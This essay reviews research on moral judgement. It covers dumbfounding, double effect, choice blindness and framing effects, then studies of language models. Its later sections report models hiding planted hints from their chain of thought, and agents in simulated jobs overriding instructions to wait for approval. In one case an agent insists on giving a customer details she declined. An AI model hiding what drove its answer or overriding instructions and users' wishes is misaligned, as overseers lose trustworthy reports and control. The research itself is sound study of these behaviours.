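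McHugh, McGann and colleagues objected in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) that people will agree with almost any reason that supports what they already think. They imagined two friends, John and Pat. John suggests a swim, and Pat says it is too much effort. John adds that there is a surfing competition, so the beach will be crowded, and Pat answers "Yeah exactly!" Pat accepts the crowd as a reason not to go, but he had turned down the swim before John mentioned it.

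They therefore set stricter tests. In their first study, they attributed a verdict to a reason only if the participant had also given that reason in his own words when asked to explain the verdict. In the next two, they also asked whether participants applied the idea of harm elsewhere, for example to boxing and contact sports. Participants counted as dumbfounded if they chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" after reading the counter-arguments.

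| Study | Participants | Chose "can't think of a reason" | Dumbfounded, leaving out everyone who endorsed a reason | Dumbfounded, under the stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 20 | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| Second | 111 | 21 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 73 (14%) |
| Third | 502 | 88 | 9 of 84 | 69 of 345 (20%) |

Royzman's team left out everyone who endorsed a reason for condemning the siblings, which is why so few people remain in the fourth column. McHugh and colleagues show that this exclusion was too broad. In the third study, 125 people said that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong, and 66 of them had endorsed one of the reasons that were supposed to explain why people condemn the affair. Somebody can expect the affair to end badly and still not think it wrong, so that expectation alone can't explain a verdict.

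The stricter tests are also flawed. The question about sport assumes that anyone who condemns the siblings because of harm must think it wrong for two people to do anything that might be harmful. Hardly anyone holds that view, and only one person in the second study answered consistently with it. A person can reasonably think that boxers know what they are risking and that Julie and Mark were risking too much for one evening. Asking people to write down their reason is fairer, but it still measures whether they can put a reason into words, and they might be influenced by a risk they don't think to mention.

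A more direct test is to make it harder for people to find reasons and see whether their verdicts change. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), by the same team, reports a study of 1,686 people, some of whom had to think about moral cases with part of their attention on something else. The distracted people gave fewer reasons and were dumbfounded more often, but they did not change their verdicts more than the others. So their verdicts did not depend on having a reason ready, at least at the moment of the challenge. The verdicts might still have depended on reasons that people had considered years before, like the forgotten evidence in Goldman's example.

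In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the task outside the West, with students in China, a sample from India, and one mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Besides the siblings and Heinz, the cases included a laboratory assistant who eats flesh from a corpse, and someone who pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes with the same title as the original study, dumbfounding appeared in all three samples. The corpse case produced the most dumbfounding in China and the bridge case produced the most in the other two samples, whereas the sibling case usually produces the most in Western samples.

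The result for the bridge is odd because pushing a man to his death harms him gravely, and it is hard to believe that people who condemned it had no reason at all. More likely they meant that they could not answer the point about the five lives saved. "I can't think of a reason" may often mean "I can't think of a reason that outweighs yours", which is much less surprising to admit after losing an argument.

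McHugh and Zhang's team explain dumbfounding as a result of how people learn. They suggest that people become quick at classing acts as wrong by doing it repeatedly, and can struggle to give reasons when nobody has discussed the matter with them, as is often the case with taboos. If this is right, the dumbfounded student, like Mill's dyer, has learned from cases and never had the rule. Unlike the dyer, who could see when a batch came out badly, the student may never have found out whether his judgements were right.

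The studies suggest that most people who condemn Julie and Mark can give a reason. In McHugh and McGann's third study, 88 of the 377 people who said the act was wrong (23%) admitted that they couldn't think why. Haidt's comparison of reason to a lawyer might lead one to expect a far larger share, but the result doesn't refute him, because on his view people can usually find reasons for a verdict they have already reached.

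### Verdicts that follow unstated principles

Dumbfounded people give no reasons for their verdicts, but more often people give reasons that don't fit their verdicts. To detect this mismatch, researchers need pairs of cases that differ in only one respect, because a reason for judging the two cases differently would have to mention that difference.

Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006) tested three such differences in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. They wrote matching pairs of stories about harming someone and asked people to judge both stories in a pair. When someone judged one act worse than the other, the researchers asked why. They counted an answer as adequate if it named any real difference between the stories that could explain the different verdicts.

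| People tend to judge harm as worse when someone... | Share whose reasons could explain their verdicts |
|---|---|
| causes it by acting, not by failing to act | 81% |
| causes it through physical contact with the victim | 60% |
| uses it as a means to a goal, instead of foreseeing it as a side effect | 32% |

Whether people can explain their verdicts depends on the distinction they are drawing. Most know that they treat killing as worse than letting die, but about two-thirds could not explain why using someone's death as a means seemed worse to them than foreseeing it as a side effect, even though their verdicts had just followed that distinction.

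Philosophers call the last distinction the principle of double effect. It holds that harming somebody for a greater good may be permissible if the harm is only a side effect, but not if it is the means. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, studied it with about 5,000 visitors to a website. In one case, Denise can turn a runaway train away from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. In another, Frank can stop the train by shoving a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Of those who judged each case first, 89% thought that Denise may turn the train and 11% thought that Frank may shove the man.

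These two cases differ in several ways. Frank touches his victim and creates a new threat to him, while Denise touches no one and redirects an existing threat. The researchers therefore wrote a more closely matched pair, in which someone throws a switch both times and sends the train onto a loop that leads back to the five. In Ned's case, a heavy man stands on the loop, and the train will stop because it hits him. In Oscar's case, a heavy object on the loop will stop the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of it. 56% of participants thought it was permissible for Ned to throw the switch, and 72% thought it was permissible for Oscar.

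Hauser and colleagues found the same general pattern of verdicts among men and women, and across the ages, religions and levels of education for which they had enough participants. When asked for justifications, most people gave none that could account for their verdicts. The researchers concluded that the principle of double effect may guide people's verdicts even though people can't identify it by introspection.

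That conclusion is about groups, and it is weaker for individuals. Since the approval rates for Denise and Frank differ by 78 points, at least 78% of people would judge the two cases differently. For Ned and Oscar the difference is only 16 points. If everyone whose verdict changes between those cases changes it in the same direction, 84% of people would give the same verdict on both. Most people, then, may not be following the principle at all when nothing else separates the cases.

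Hauser's involvement is a reason to check these results, because Harvard found him responsible for scientific misconduct in 2010. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in federally funded health research, published findings that he had fabricated and falsified data. Those findings concern experiments on monkeys, mainly on how they learn patterns and interpret gestures, and not the surveys of moral judgement. Other researchers have since repeatedly found the large gap between people's judgements of turning the trolley and of shoving the man. The figures on justification have been checked much less, and they depend on how the researchers sorted people's written answers.

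### The comparison with grammar

Hauser and colleagues compare moral verdicts with verdicts about grammar. English speakers say "the big red barn" and notice something wrong with "the red big barn", but few can state the rule for ordering adjectives. Linguists discover such rules by collecting speakers' verdicts on carefully chosen sentences, not by asking speakers to explain them. Similarly, Hauser and colleagues distinguish the operative principles that guide people's moral verdicts from the expressed principles that people offer in support of them.

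The comparison shows that a person can follow a complicated rule very consistently without knowing what it is, so a bad explanation is not a sign of random judging. The governor who finds for the servant because of how the master answers could be following such a rule.

The analogy between moral judgement and grammar fails on the question of who is right. If nearly all speakers of a dialect accept a sentence, it is grammatical in that dialect, because the dialect is just how they speak. Careful speakers can make slips, but they can't all be wrong about the rules, whereas a whole town can be wrong about slavery. So a linguist who works out the rule behind speakers' verdicts has found the standard for those verdicts, but a psychologist who works out the rule behind moral verdicts has only found out how people judge, and someone still has to ask whether the rule is a good one.

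People also treat linguistic and moral rules differently once they become aware of them. Nobody starts saying "the red big barn" on learning that the usual word order has no obvious point. But in the 2006 study, people who realised that physical contact had influenced their judgements were often unwilling to accept that it mattered morally. This supports Mill's case for stating general rules. A judge who never puts the influence of contact into words might well go on being swayed by it, and would have no occasion to object.

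### Defending an opinion one did not give

In the experiments described so far, people kept their verdicts after losing their reasons. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg set up the opposite case in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people in Sweden a two-page survey on a clipboard and asked how far they agreed with twelve moral statements, some about general principles and some about current issues in the news. One was about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to combat crime and terrorism.

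Two of the statements on the first page were on a slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when people folded the page over. This exposed the same statements with their meaning reversed. Someone who had agreed that governments should forbid such monitoring would turn back to find his mark beside a statement that they should permit it. The researchers then asked him to read out some of the statements and explain his answers.

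People did not notice most of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. About half argued unequivocally at least once for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes before. Hall and Johansson call this failure to notice choice blindness.

The reasons participants gave for the reversed opinion cannot have led them to it, because they had never held that opinion. They gave these reasons sincerely, presumably because they took the mark on the page as a record of what they thought and worked out why a sensible person might think so. People may do much the same when the mark does record their opinion, and neither they nor their listeners could tell from the quality of the argument whether the reasons had led to the opinion or been worked out afterwards.

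Hall's survey also casts some doubt on how firmly people held the opinions they defended. Someone who readily argues either side of a question about government monitoring may have had no firm view of it, in which case there was little for him to explain. The dumbfounded students, by contrast, held views that almost nothing could shift. Hall's survey does not show that people would defend killing the innocent if their answers had been altered to endorse it.

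### Stated reasons in language models

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons language models give for their answers to moral dilemmas. They put six well-known dilemmas, including Heinz's, to 13 models and collected more than 600 answers. Other language models then sorted the answers by the six stages through which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought people's moral reasoning develops. At the bottom, people want to avoid punishment. In the middle they appeal to what others expect and to law and order, and at the top to rights and universal principles.

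86% of the models' answers fell in the top two stages of moral reasoning, compared with about 20% of human answers. Only 10% of the models' answers fell in the fourth stage, which usually accounts for half of human answers. The smallest model's arguments were nearly as advanced as the largest model's. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to play a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the vocabulary of mature moral reasoning without what is supposed to underlie it, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

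They then compared each model's justification with the choice it made. In most models the two broadly agreed. The association between them was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (one is no help in predicting the other) to 1 (one fully predicts the other). In some models, though, the justification appealed to universal principles while the choice seemed to suit a lower stage, where people follow rules or try to please. This gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained specifically for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and a version of Qwen3-235B.

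Kasat and colleagues overstate the mismatches by calling them contradictions. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their choices, because people at any stage can defend either choice. Heinz may refuse to steal because he is afraid of prison, or because he believes the pharmacist has rights. If a model writes that human dignity comes first and then advises Heinz not to steal, it may only be taking the pharmacist's dignity into account too. The scorers were also language models, which might have assigned higher stages because of such vocabulary, and no people checked their work.

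A match between stated reasons and verdicts would prove little, because the governor who detests the master writes opinions that fit his decisions perfectly. A reason is faithful if it reports what actually produced the verdict. To test for this, an experimenter has to know something about the cause, and the simplest way is to supply it.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12% of the time. They explained their choice by the knit or the feel of the fabric. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had made any difference.

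In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models several multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always labelled A, then asked them a new question. The models often answered A when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that made A seem sensible without mentioning the pattern.

Those models did not write the long chains of thought that later models were trained to produce. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two models that did. They added a hint to each question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. On average, the chain of thought mentioned using the hint in only about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for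 DeepSeek R1. A hint like the professor's opinion would be a poor basis for a moral verdict, and someone who read only the chain of thought would usually not have known about it.

Contradictions can also reveal unfaithful reasons. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether X was larger or later than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger or later than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, as Hall's participants did for opposite sides of an issue. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o-mini did this kind of thing on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 0.04% when it wrote out a chain of thought.

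Two tests of the reasons given by Claude 3.7 Sonnet measured different things. Chen's team planted a hint that the model could use without any working, and the model failed to mention it three times out of four. Arcuschin's team planted no hint and asked factual questions that a good model could often answer correctly, and the model almost never defended both sides of a question. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, repeated the hint experiment with clues that a model could not use without working something out. The working then nearly always appeared in the chain of thought. A chain of thought therefore seems to be most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer, and anyone who reads one to check on a model has to rely on the model needing it.

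On moral questions, the reasoning a model writes before its verdict may have little to do with that verdict, because the model can usually answer without it. For example, a model can usually answer whether Heinz should steal the drug in one word, without any working. Chen's 25% can't be assumed to hold for moral verdicts, however, because most of the questions in these experiments were about facts, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

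### Unfaithful reasons and reliable verdicts

These experiments don't show that the verdicts were wrong. There is no agreed answer about Julie and Mark's story, so we can't tell whether the students who struggled to justify their verdicts judged it better or worse than those who could. When a model follows a hint without mentioning it, its answer is still right if the hint was right. The shoppers gave false explanations for their choices, but the four pairs of stockings were identical, so no choice was worse than another.

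The experiments undermine the use of reasons as evidence about verdicts. The strength of that evidence depends on how often good and bad judges can produce convincing reasons. Suppose a colony has 100 governors, 50 of them reliable, and that 40 of the reliable governors and 35 of the others can write a convincing opinion. Before we read anything, a governor is 50% likely to be reliable. If he writes a convincing opinion, the probability rises to 53%, because 40 of the 75 governors who can write one are reliable. If he can't, it falls to 40%, because 10 of the remaining 25 are reliable.

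The numbers are invented, and no experiment described here supplies real ones, because none scored the same people on both their moral verdicts and their reasons. But they illustrate why fluent reasons are weak evidence of good judgement when nearly everybody can produce them. Failing to give reasons would be slightly stronger evidence of bad judgement, though not enough to dismiss a governor whose decisions have held up. Language models can almost always produce an argument, so the mere presence of a good one is almost no evidence that their verdicts are reliable.

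Faithful reasons can also be useful because they give others something to check. If the governor says he ruled for the servant because a page was missing from the master's ledger, someone can look at the ledger. A faithful reason may also count against the verdict. If the governor admits that he ruled against the master because the master is a foreigner, he has accurately reported the cause of his decision, and the master has strong grounds for an appeal.

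## Experiments on whether verdicts survive irrelevant changes

Someone who distrusts the governor's reasons can ignore them and test his verdicts. She can bring him the same dispute twice, changing something irrelevant, such as which party speaks first, and see whether he decides it the same way. Psychologists have run experiments like this on people for decades, and researchers now run them on language models too.

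### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument from framing effects

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used these experiments to argue that people cannot trust their moral intuitions without further support. Demaree-Cotton quotes the argument from his work of 2008. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where these are unreliable, and they ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified without inferential confirmation.
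2. Moral intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that they are.
5. So moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without inferential confirmation.

Inferential confirmation is support from something else the person believes, such as what the governor knows about his record on appeal.

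Goldman could accept what the argument assumes about justification, and it seems fair to expect people to know that framing affects moral judgements. Few have read the experiments, but anyone who has heard two good lawyers describe the same act knows that it can sound better or worse. The claim that framing effects make intuitions unreliable is more doubtful, because it leaves out the size of the effects. A thermometer may read a tenth of a degree too high in sunlight, but nobody would call it unreliable for that.

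The conclusion covers only cases where framing has an effect, but Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the effects are large and varied enough for informed people to assign "a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general".

### How often the frame decides the verdict

Demaree-Cotton replies that Sinnott-Armstrong never works out how likely a frame is to determine someone's verdict. On her definition, a frame does this if the person would have given an incompatible verdict had only the frame been different. Framing makes an intuition unreliable only if this is sufficiently likely, so Sinnott-Armstrong has to show that it is likely in many circumstances, not just that framing has some effect.

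She estimates how likely a verdict is to depend on the frame from the difference between two groups. If 90% of people call an act right under one wording and 20% do under another, she takes 70% of verdicts to depend on the wording. She applied this method to every relevant study that she knew of that asked for moral judgements. Her table contains 42 comparisons, 30 of which showed an effect that she counted. In those 30, the groups differed by 4 to 40 percentage points, and by 20 on average, so she estimates that about 80% of people would have given the same verdict under the other frame. Including the twelve comparisons with no significant effect raises that estimate to about 84%.

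Demaree-Cotton argues that 80% is well clear of Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unjustified belief, which had a 45% chance of error. She is inclined to think it good enough for some initial justification, though she admits that her sense of where to draw the line is not strong. (As with the car sale, the 80% measures how many people are steady, and steady people can all be wrong.)

The largest effects came from a 2012 study by Alex Wiegmann and colleagues, who varied the order of five trolley cases. In one case, the share of participants who said that a man should not turn the trolley was 32% when the most acceptable case came first and 72% when the least acceptable case did. Demaree-Cotton gives this study less weight because it had only 25 people in each group.

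She also thinks researchers have been testing unusually fragile verdicts. The order of the cases hardly affects verdicts on pushing a man off the footbridge. Outside ethics, framing has little or no effect when people feel strongly about the question, as they often do about abortion. Ordinary moral verdicts may therefore be steadier than verdicts about trolleys. This is plausible, but it gives the governor only limited reassurance. People don't need his judgement in clear cases, such as whether masters may murder their servants. They bring him disputes that could go either way, and framing is likely to matter most in those.

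A real hearing may also contain several frames at once, such as who speaks first, how the clerk words the complaint and which case came before. If three independent frames each had a 20% chance of determining the verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton answers this objection by saying that nobody had studied how such frames combine, and that they might often cancel out.

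### The meta-analysis

Sinnott-Armstrong and four co-authors replied to Demaree-Cotton in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021). They object that a difference between two groups does not show how likely any one person is to change his verdict. Suppose half the governors in an empire side with whoever speaks first and the other half with whoever speaks last. The servant will win before half of them whether he speaks first or last. The difference between the orders is zero, so Demaree-Cotton's method would imply that the order affects no governor's verdict, even though it affects every governor's.

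The objection is correct. As in the car-sale study, the difference between the groups gives only the minimum number of reversals, so her 80% is the maximum share of people who could have kept their verdicts.

McDonald and colleagues combined the published results on one kind of framing, in which one version describes outcomes as gains (lives saved) and the other describes the same outcomes as losses (lives lost). They found 109 articles reporting 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They measured the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which is how much answers vary within a group. In experiments that showed each frame to different people, *d* was 0.50. If ratings of blame from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 20, an effect of this size would move the average by 10 points.

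That figure is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Small experiments vary a lot by chance, so some should have found weak effects or none, but few such results appeared in print. A suspicious number of published results also lay just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues used a method called trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies until the weak results balance the strong ones. Adding 93 of these lowered *d* to 0.22, or 4.4 points on the scale for blame. The method is crude, particularly when the real effect differs between experiments, as it seems to here, so the true average could well lie between the two figures.

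McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but the effects they report are no larger than hers. If a yes-or-no question divides people about evenly and the strength of their leanings follows a normal distribution, an effect of 0.50 would raise approval from about 40% to about 60%, which matches her average difference of 20 points. An effect of 0.22 would raise it only from about 46% to 54%. The two sides disagree over the objection about individuals and over how much error is too much.

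It is also unclear how many of these experiments are about moral error. About 85% of the results came from one problem, devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981, or variants of it. In it, a disease will kill 600 people unless somebody acts. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the original experiment, 72% of people favoured the certain programme. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programme as one under which 400 people will die, only 22% favoured it.

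Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a reasonable official might think either permissible. If so, someone who switches between them when the description changes has made no moral mistake, although it is disturbing that the description decided their choice. Studies also usually ask people which programme they favour, which does not show whether they think they ought to choose it. Demaree-Cotton left the problem out of her estimate for this kind of reason. McDonald and colleagues also excluded studies of mere preference, but counted decisions about other people's lives as moral judgements.

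Some critics add that the descriptions are not equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain programme would then be better under the first description than under the second, so people would be right to respond differently. McDonald and colleagues accept that researchers would have to check this case by case.

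A similar difficulty affects questions that look interchangeable. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (2010) asked people about 15 situations, using "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". People were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. This makes sense, because a person can do something wrong through an innocent mistake and not be to blame. An experimenter who treated the four words as synonyms would have mistaken answers to different questions for a framing effect.

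### Asking the same person twice

Researchers have to show the same people both frames to count how many individuals reverse their verdicts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements, a more cautious claim than Sinnott-Armstrong's earlier one about moral intuitions in general.

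A count of reversals can exaggerate the effect of framing, though, because people sometimes reverse their verdicts even when the framing stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured how often this happens in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*. They gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas about killing one person to save five. About a week later, the participants judged the dilemmas again in the same order, with only the characters' names changed. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not".

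On average, 14% of verdicts moved from one side of the scale to the other. The figure was 8% in the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, and 20% in the one about a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. The average reversal covered about half the scale, so not all of them were small shifts around the middle. If each dilemma has exactly one right answer, a reversal rate of 14% means people were wrong at least 7% of the time.

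Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that many of the reversals came from people thinking about the dilemmas during the week and changing their minds for good reasons. A considered change of mind ought to last, but when 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had reversed a verdict before were more likely to reverse again. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their minds because of reflection or discussion, and they accounted for about 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. Some reversals may come from careless clicking, which would make people's convictions steadier than their recorded verdicts.

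The study also offers evidence on a question Demaree-Cotton left open about framing, which is whether everyone is unsteady occasionally or a few people are unsteady all the time. After a week, 46% of participants had reversed no verdicts, 33% had reversed one, and only about 5% had reversed three or more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing each verdict, about 40% would have reversed none. That is only a little below the actual 46%, so the unsteadiness seems to be fairly widespread. Testing candidates for the governorship would remove a few very unsteady ones, but most of the rest would still reverse themselves now and then. Framing might work differently, since a person whose verdicts are steady from week to week could still be easily swayed by how a case is described.

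Studies that count how many people change their verdict when a case is reworded should also count how many change it when the wording stays the same. If 20% changed their verdicts after a rewording, and 14% would have done so anyway, the rewording would explain only about 6 of the 20 percentage points. Comparing separate groups, each given one wording, avoids this problem because random reversals in opposite directions largely cancel out. But reversals caused by the rewording can cancel out in the same way, so researchers need both designs.

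None of this settles how much unsteadiness is acceptable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong rightly point out that an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard, and that mistakes about killing people do serious harm. But a passenger can stay at home if no aeroplane is safe enough, whereas somebody has to decide the servant's case. A governor who is wrong 20% of the time is still worth having if everyone else available is wrong more often.

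### Strength and confidence

In *Reliable but not home free?* (2016), the philosopher James Andow argued against Demaree-Cotton that even if people mostly keep the same intuitions, framing can still change how strongly they hold them. Suppose the governor finds for the servant whoever speaks first, but feels certain when she speaks first and hesitant when the master does. If a local custom favours the master, the governor may set it aside only when he feels certain, and then the order of speaking will decide the case. Philosophers face the same problem when they reject a moral theory because it conflicts with a strong intuition.

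Intuitions about which features of a case matter may be steadier than verdicts on the case. Andow tested this idea in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (2018). He thought his results did not prove it but left the burden of proof on those who say framing undermines such intuitions.

Demaree-Cotton's figures support the same conclusion. Twelve of her 42 comparisons concern general principles, such as whether killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. Order changed responses to these by an average of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 19 points for verdicts on particular cases. All twelve come from one study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, and the gap is smaller among the professional philosophers they tested. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) later confirmed that philosophers' expertise does not seem to protect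 them from order effects. Even a steady principle would not be enough for the governor, because he could be sure that broken promises matter and still be swayed by who speaks first when he decides how much this one matters.

If people could tell which of their intuitions were fragile, they could rely on the others. In a 2010 study, the psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright found some evidence that they can. People tended to be less confident about the cases where the order of presentation changed their answers. A governor could then ask for a second hearing when he felt unsure.

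Whether confidence is a sign of accuracy depends on where it comes from. Dario Cecchini, in *Moral intuition, strength, and metacognition* (2022), argues that a strong moral intuition is one a person is confident in, and that this confidence reflects how easily he processes the case. The governor could find wage disputes easy to process because he has long experience with them, or because he has heard all his life that servants lie. In the second case, his confidence would show only that the prejudice was familiar.

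Research on factual questions also shows that confidence can mislead in this way. Asher Koriat (2008) found that people were more confident in answers that more people gave. Confident people were more often right on questions that most people got right, but more often wrong on questions that most people got wrong. A white townsman in *Huckleberry Finn* who is confident that slavery is acceptable would be a moral example. Low confidence may therefore be a useful warning that a verdict is unstable, but high confidence is evidence of accuracy only where most people tend to be right.

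### Stable intuitions that contradict each other

Framing effects still look solid, but attempts to repeat much of the priming research in social psychology have failed, as the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2025) points out in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*. In priming experiments, something like sitting at a dirty desk was supposed to make people judge differently. These experiments were part of the support for a view many researchers once held, that framing effects show slight influences can push moral verdicts almost anywhere. Knobe suggests that people may have several stable intuitions that contradict each other, rather than intuitions that framing makes unstable.

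Knobe reports three intuitions about the disease problem. The certain programme seems right when the description mentions lives saved, the gamble seems right when it mentions deaths, and it seems impossible that the right answer could differ between the two descriptions. He can feel all three at once, and knowing that they conflict does not weaken them, just as two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them.

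Joint and separate judgements can conflict in much the same way. *Moral preference reversals* (Sager et al., 2024) reports six studies, with 719 participants, that compared killing a person directly to save many others with killing a person indirectly to save only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged them side by side. The reversal also appeared when the same people judged the acts both ways. Perhaps directness stands out when people judge an act on its own and the number of lives saved stands out when they can compare, in which case each response could be stable as long as the format stays the same.

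Even if Knobe is right, people's judgements are no more accurate, because at least one of his three intuitions is still false. But his view suggests a different remedy. Taking the majority verdict over repeated hearings helps only when the verdicts vary at random, so the governor would do better to hear the case in both forms, notice the conflict, and decide which of his responses to give up.

Moral verdicts are probably inconsistent both because they vary randomly and because people hold stable intuitions that conflict. When only the characters' names had changed, 14% of verdicts reversed in a week, which stable but conflicting intuitions cannot easily explain. But random variation cannot explain why 72% of people favoured a programme under one description and 22% under another.

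### Rewording a dilemma for a language model

Researchers can put the same dilemma to a language model thousands of times without its remembering the earlier attempts. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, did this with nine models that act as agents, which means that they can take actions as well as answer questions. Each model had to make one decision in each of three simulated jobs:

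- **Chemical spill:** an engineer asks an agent that monitors a factory to enter a code that will stop a leak, but its instructions say to wait for approval.
- **Smart-home sale:** a company wants its support agent to recommend better plans to customers who need them, and a confused elderly customer has already turned one down because of the cost.
- **Financial privacy:** a customer asks what data a company collects, and the agent knows the answer but has instructions to send people a link to the policy if possible.

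Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each dilemma, intended to differ only in wording. They also raised the stakes in five steps. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times, then added facts that made one option clearly better and ran another 1,000 trials. This made 3,500 trials per dilemma and 10,500 per model.

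They propose four conditions that they think any coherent way of deciding must meet, whatever its moral content:

- **Stability:** rewording a dilemma should not change how often the model takes the action. The score is 1 if the five wordings give the same rate. It is about 0 if, at every level of stakes, three wordings always lead to the action and two never do.
- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, the rate should stay the same or move in one direction. The score is the overall change divided by the total movement, with an allowance for chance. If the rates were 20%, 60%, 40%, 80% and 60%, the overall change would be 40 points and the total movement 120, for a score of about 0.33.
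- **Decisiveness:** the model should nearly always take the action or nearly never take it. If *p* is the rate, the score at each level of stakes is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when *p* is 0 or 1, 0.64 when it is 0.9, and 0 when it is 0.5.
- **Pareto viability:** when everyone concerned prefers one option and everyone in authority permits it, the model should choose it. If it does so in a share *c* of trials, the score is 2*c* − 1.

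Libert and colleagues combine the four scores by multiplying them and taking the fourth root, so a zero on any condition gives zero overall. The table shows the combined scores and the largest difference that rewording made at any one level of stakes.

| Model | Chemical spill | Financial privacy | Smart-home sale | Largest difference from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
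| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

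In one dilemma, at one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always chose the action under one wording and almost never did under another. Someone who had tested only one of these wordings 100 times would have found the model very consistent and been badly wrong about what it would do under the other.

The final column lists the worst of 15 results for each model, so it exaggerates the typical effect. A paraphrase can also change more than its author intends. In all three dilemmas the agent has to judge how strictly to take an instruction, and slight rewording can make an instruction sound stricter. But this is unlikely to explain every large difference, since eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points.

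A high score also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on the chemical spill by siding with the engineer at every level of stakes, even though the same action might be right when a leak threatens a school and wrong when the leak is already contained. In the privacy dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always told the customer what she wanted to know, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's instructions 85% to 90% of the time, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80 respectively. If only one of these policies is right, one of the two models is reliably wrong, and the scores can't be used to tell which.

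Consistency can also become stubbornness. In some trials of the privacy dilemma, the legal team told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer said she would prefer to read the policy online. The model sometimes insisted on giving her the details anyway. Libert and colleagues recognise that training models to raise these scores could make the models rigid.

The demand for decisiveness is the hardest of the four to defend. Libert and colleagues deliberately wrote dilemmas in which both courses of action are morally defensible. If both are permissible, a model that chooses each half the time makes no moral error, just as the governor makes none when he gives to the hospital one year and the school the next. Sometimes a random choice is best, for example when two equally sick patients need the last dose of a medicine. Libert and colleagues answer that nobody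 can predict or rely on a model that decides by chance. A company has good reason to care about that, and so does a customer treated worse than the last caller. These are reasons to want a settled policy, but they do not show that a model without one judges less accurately.
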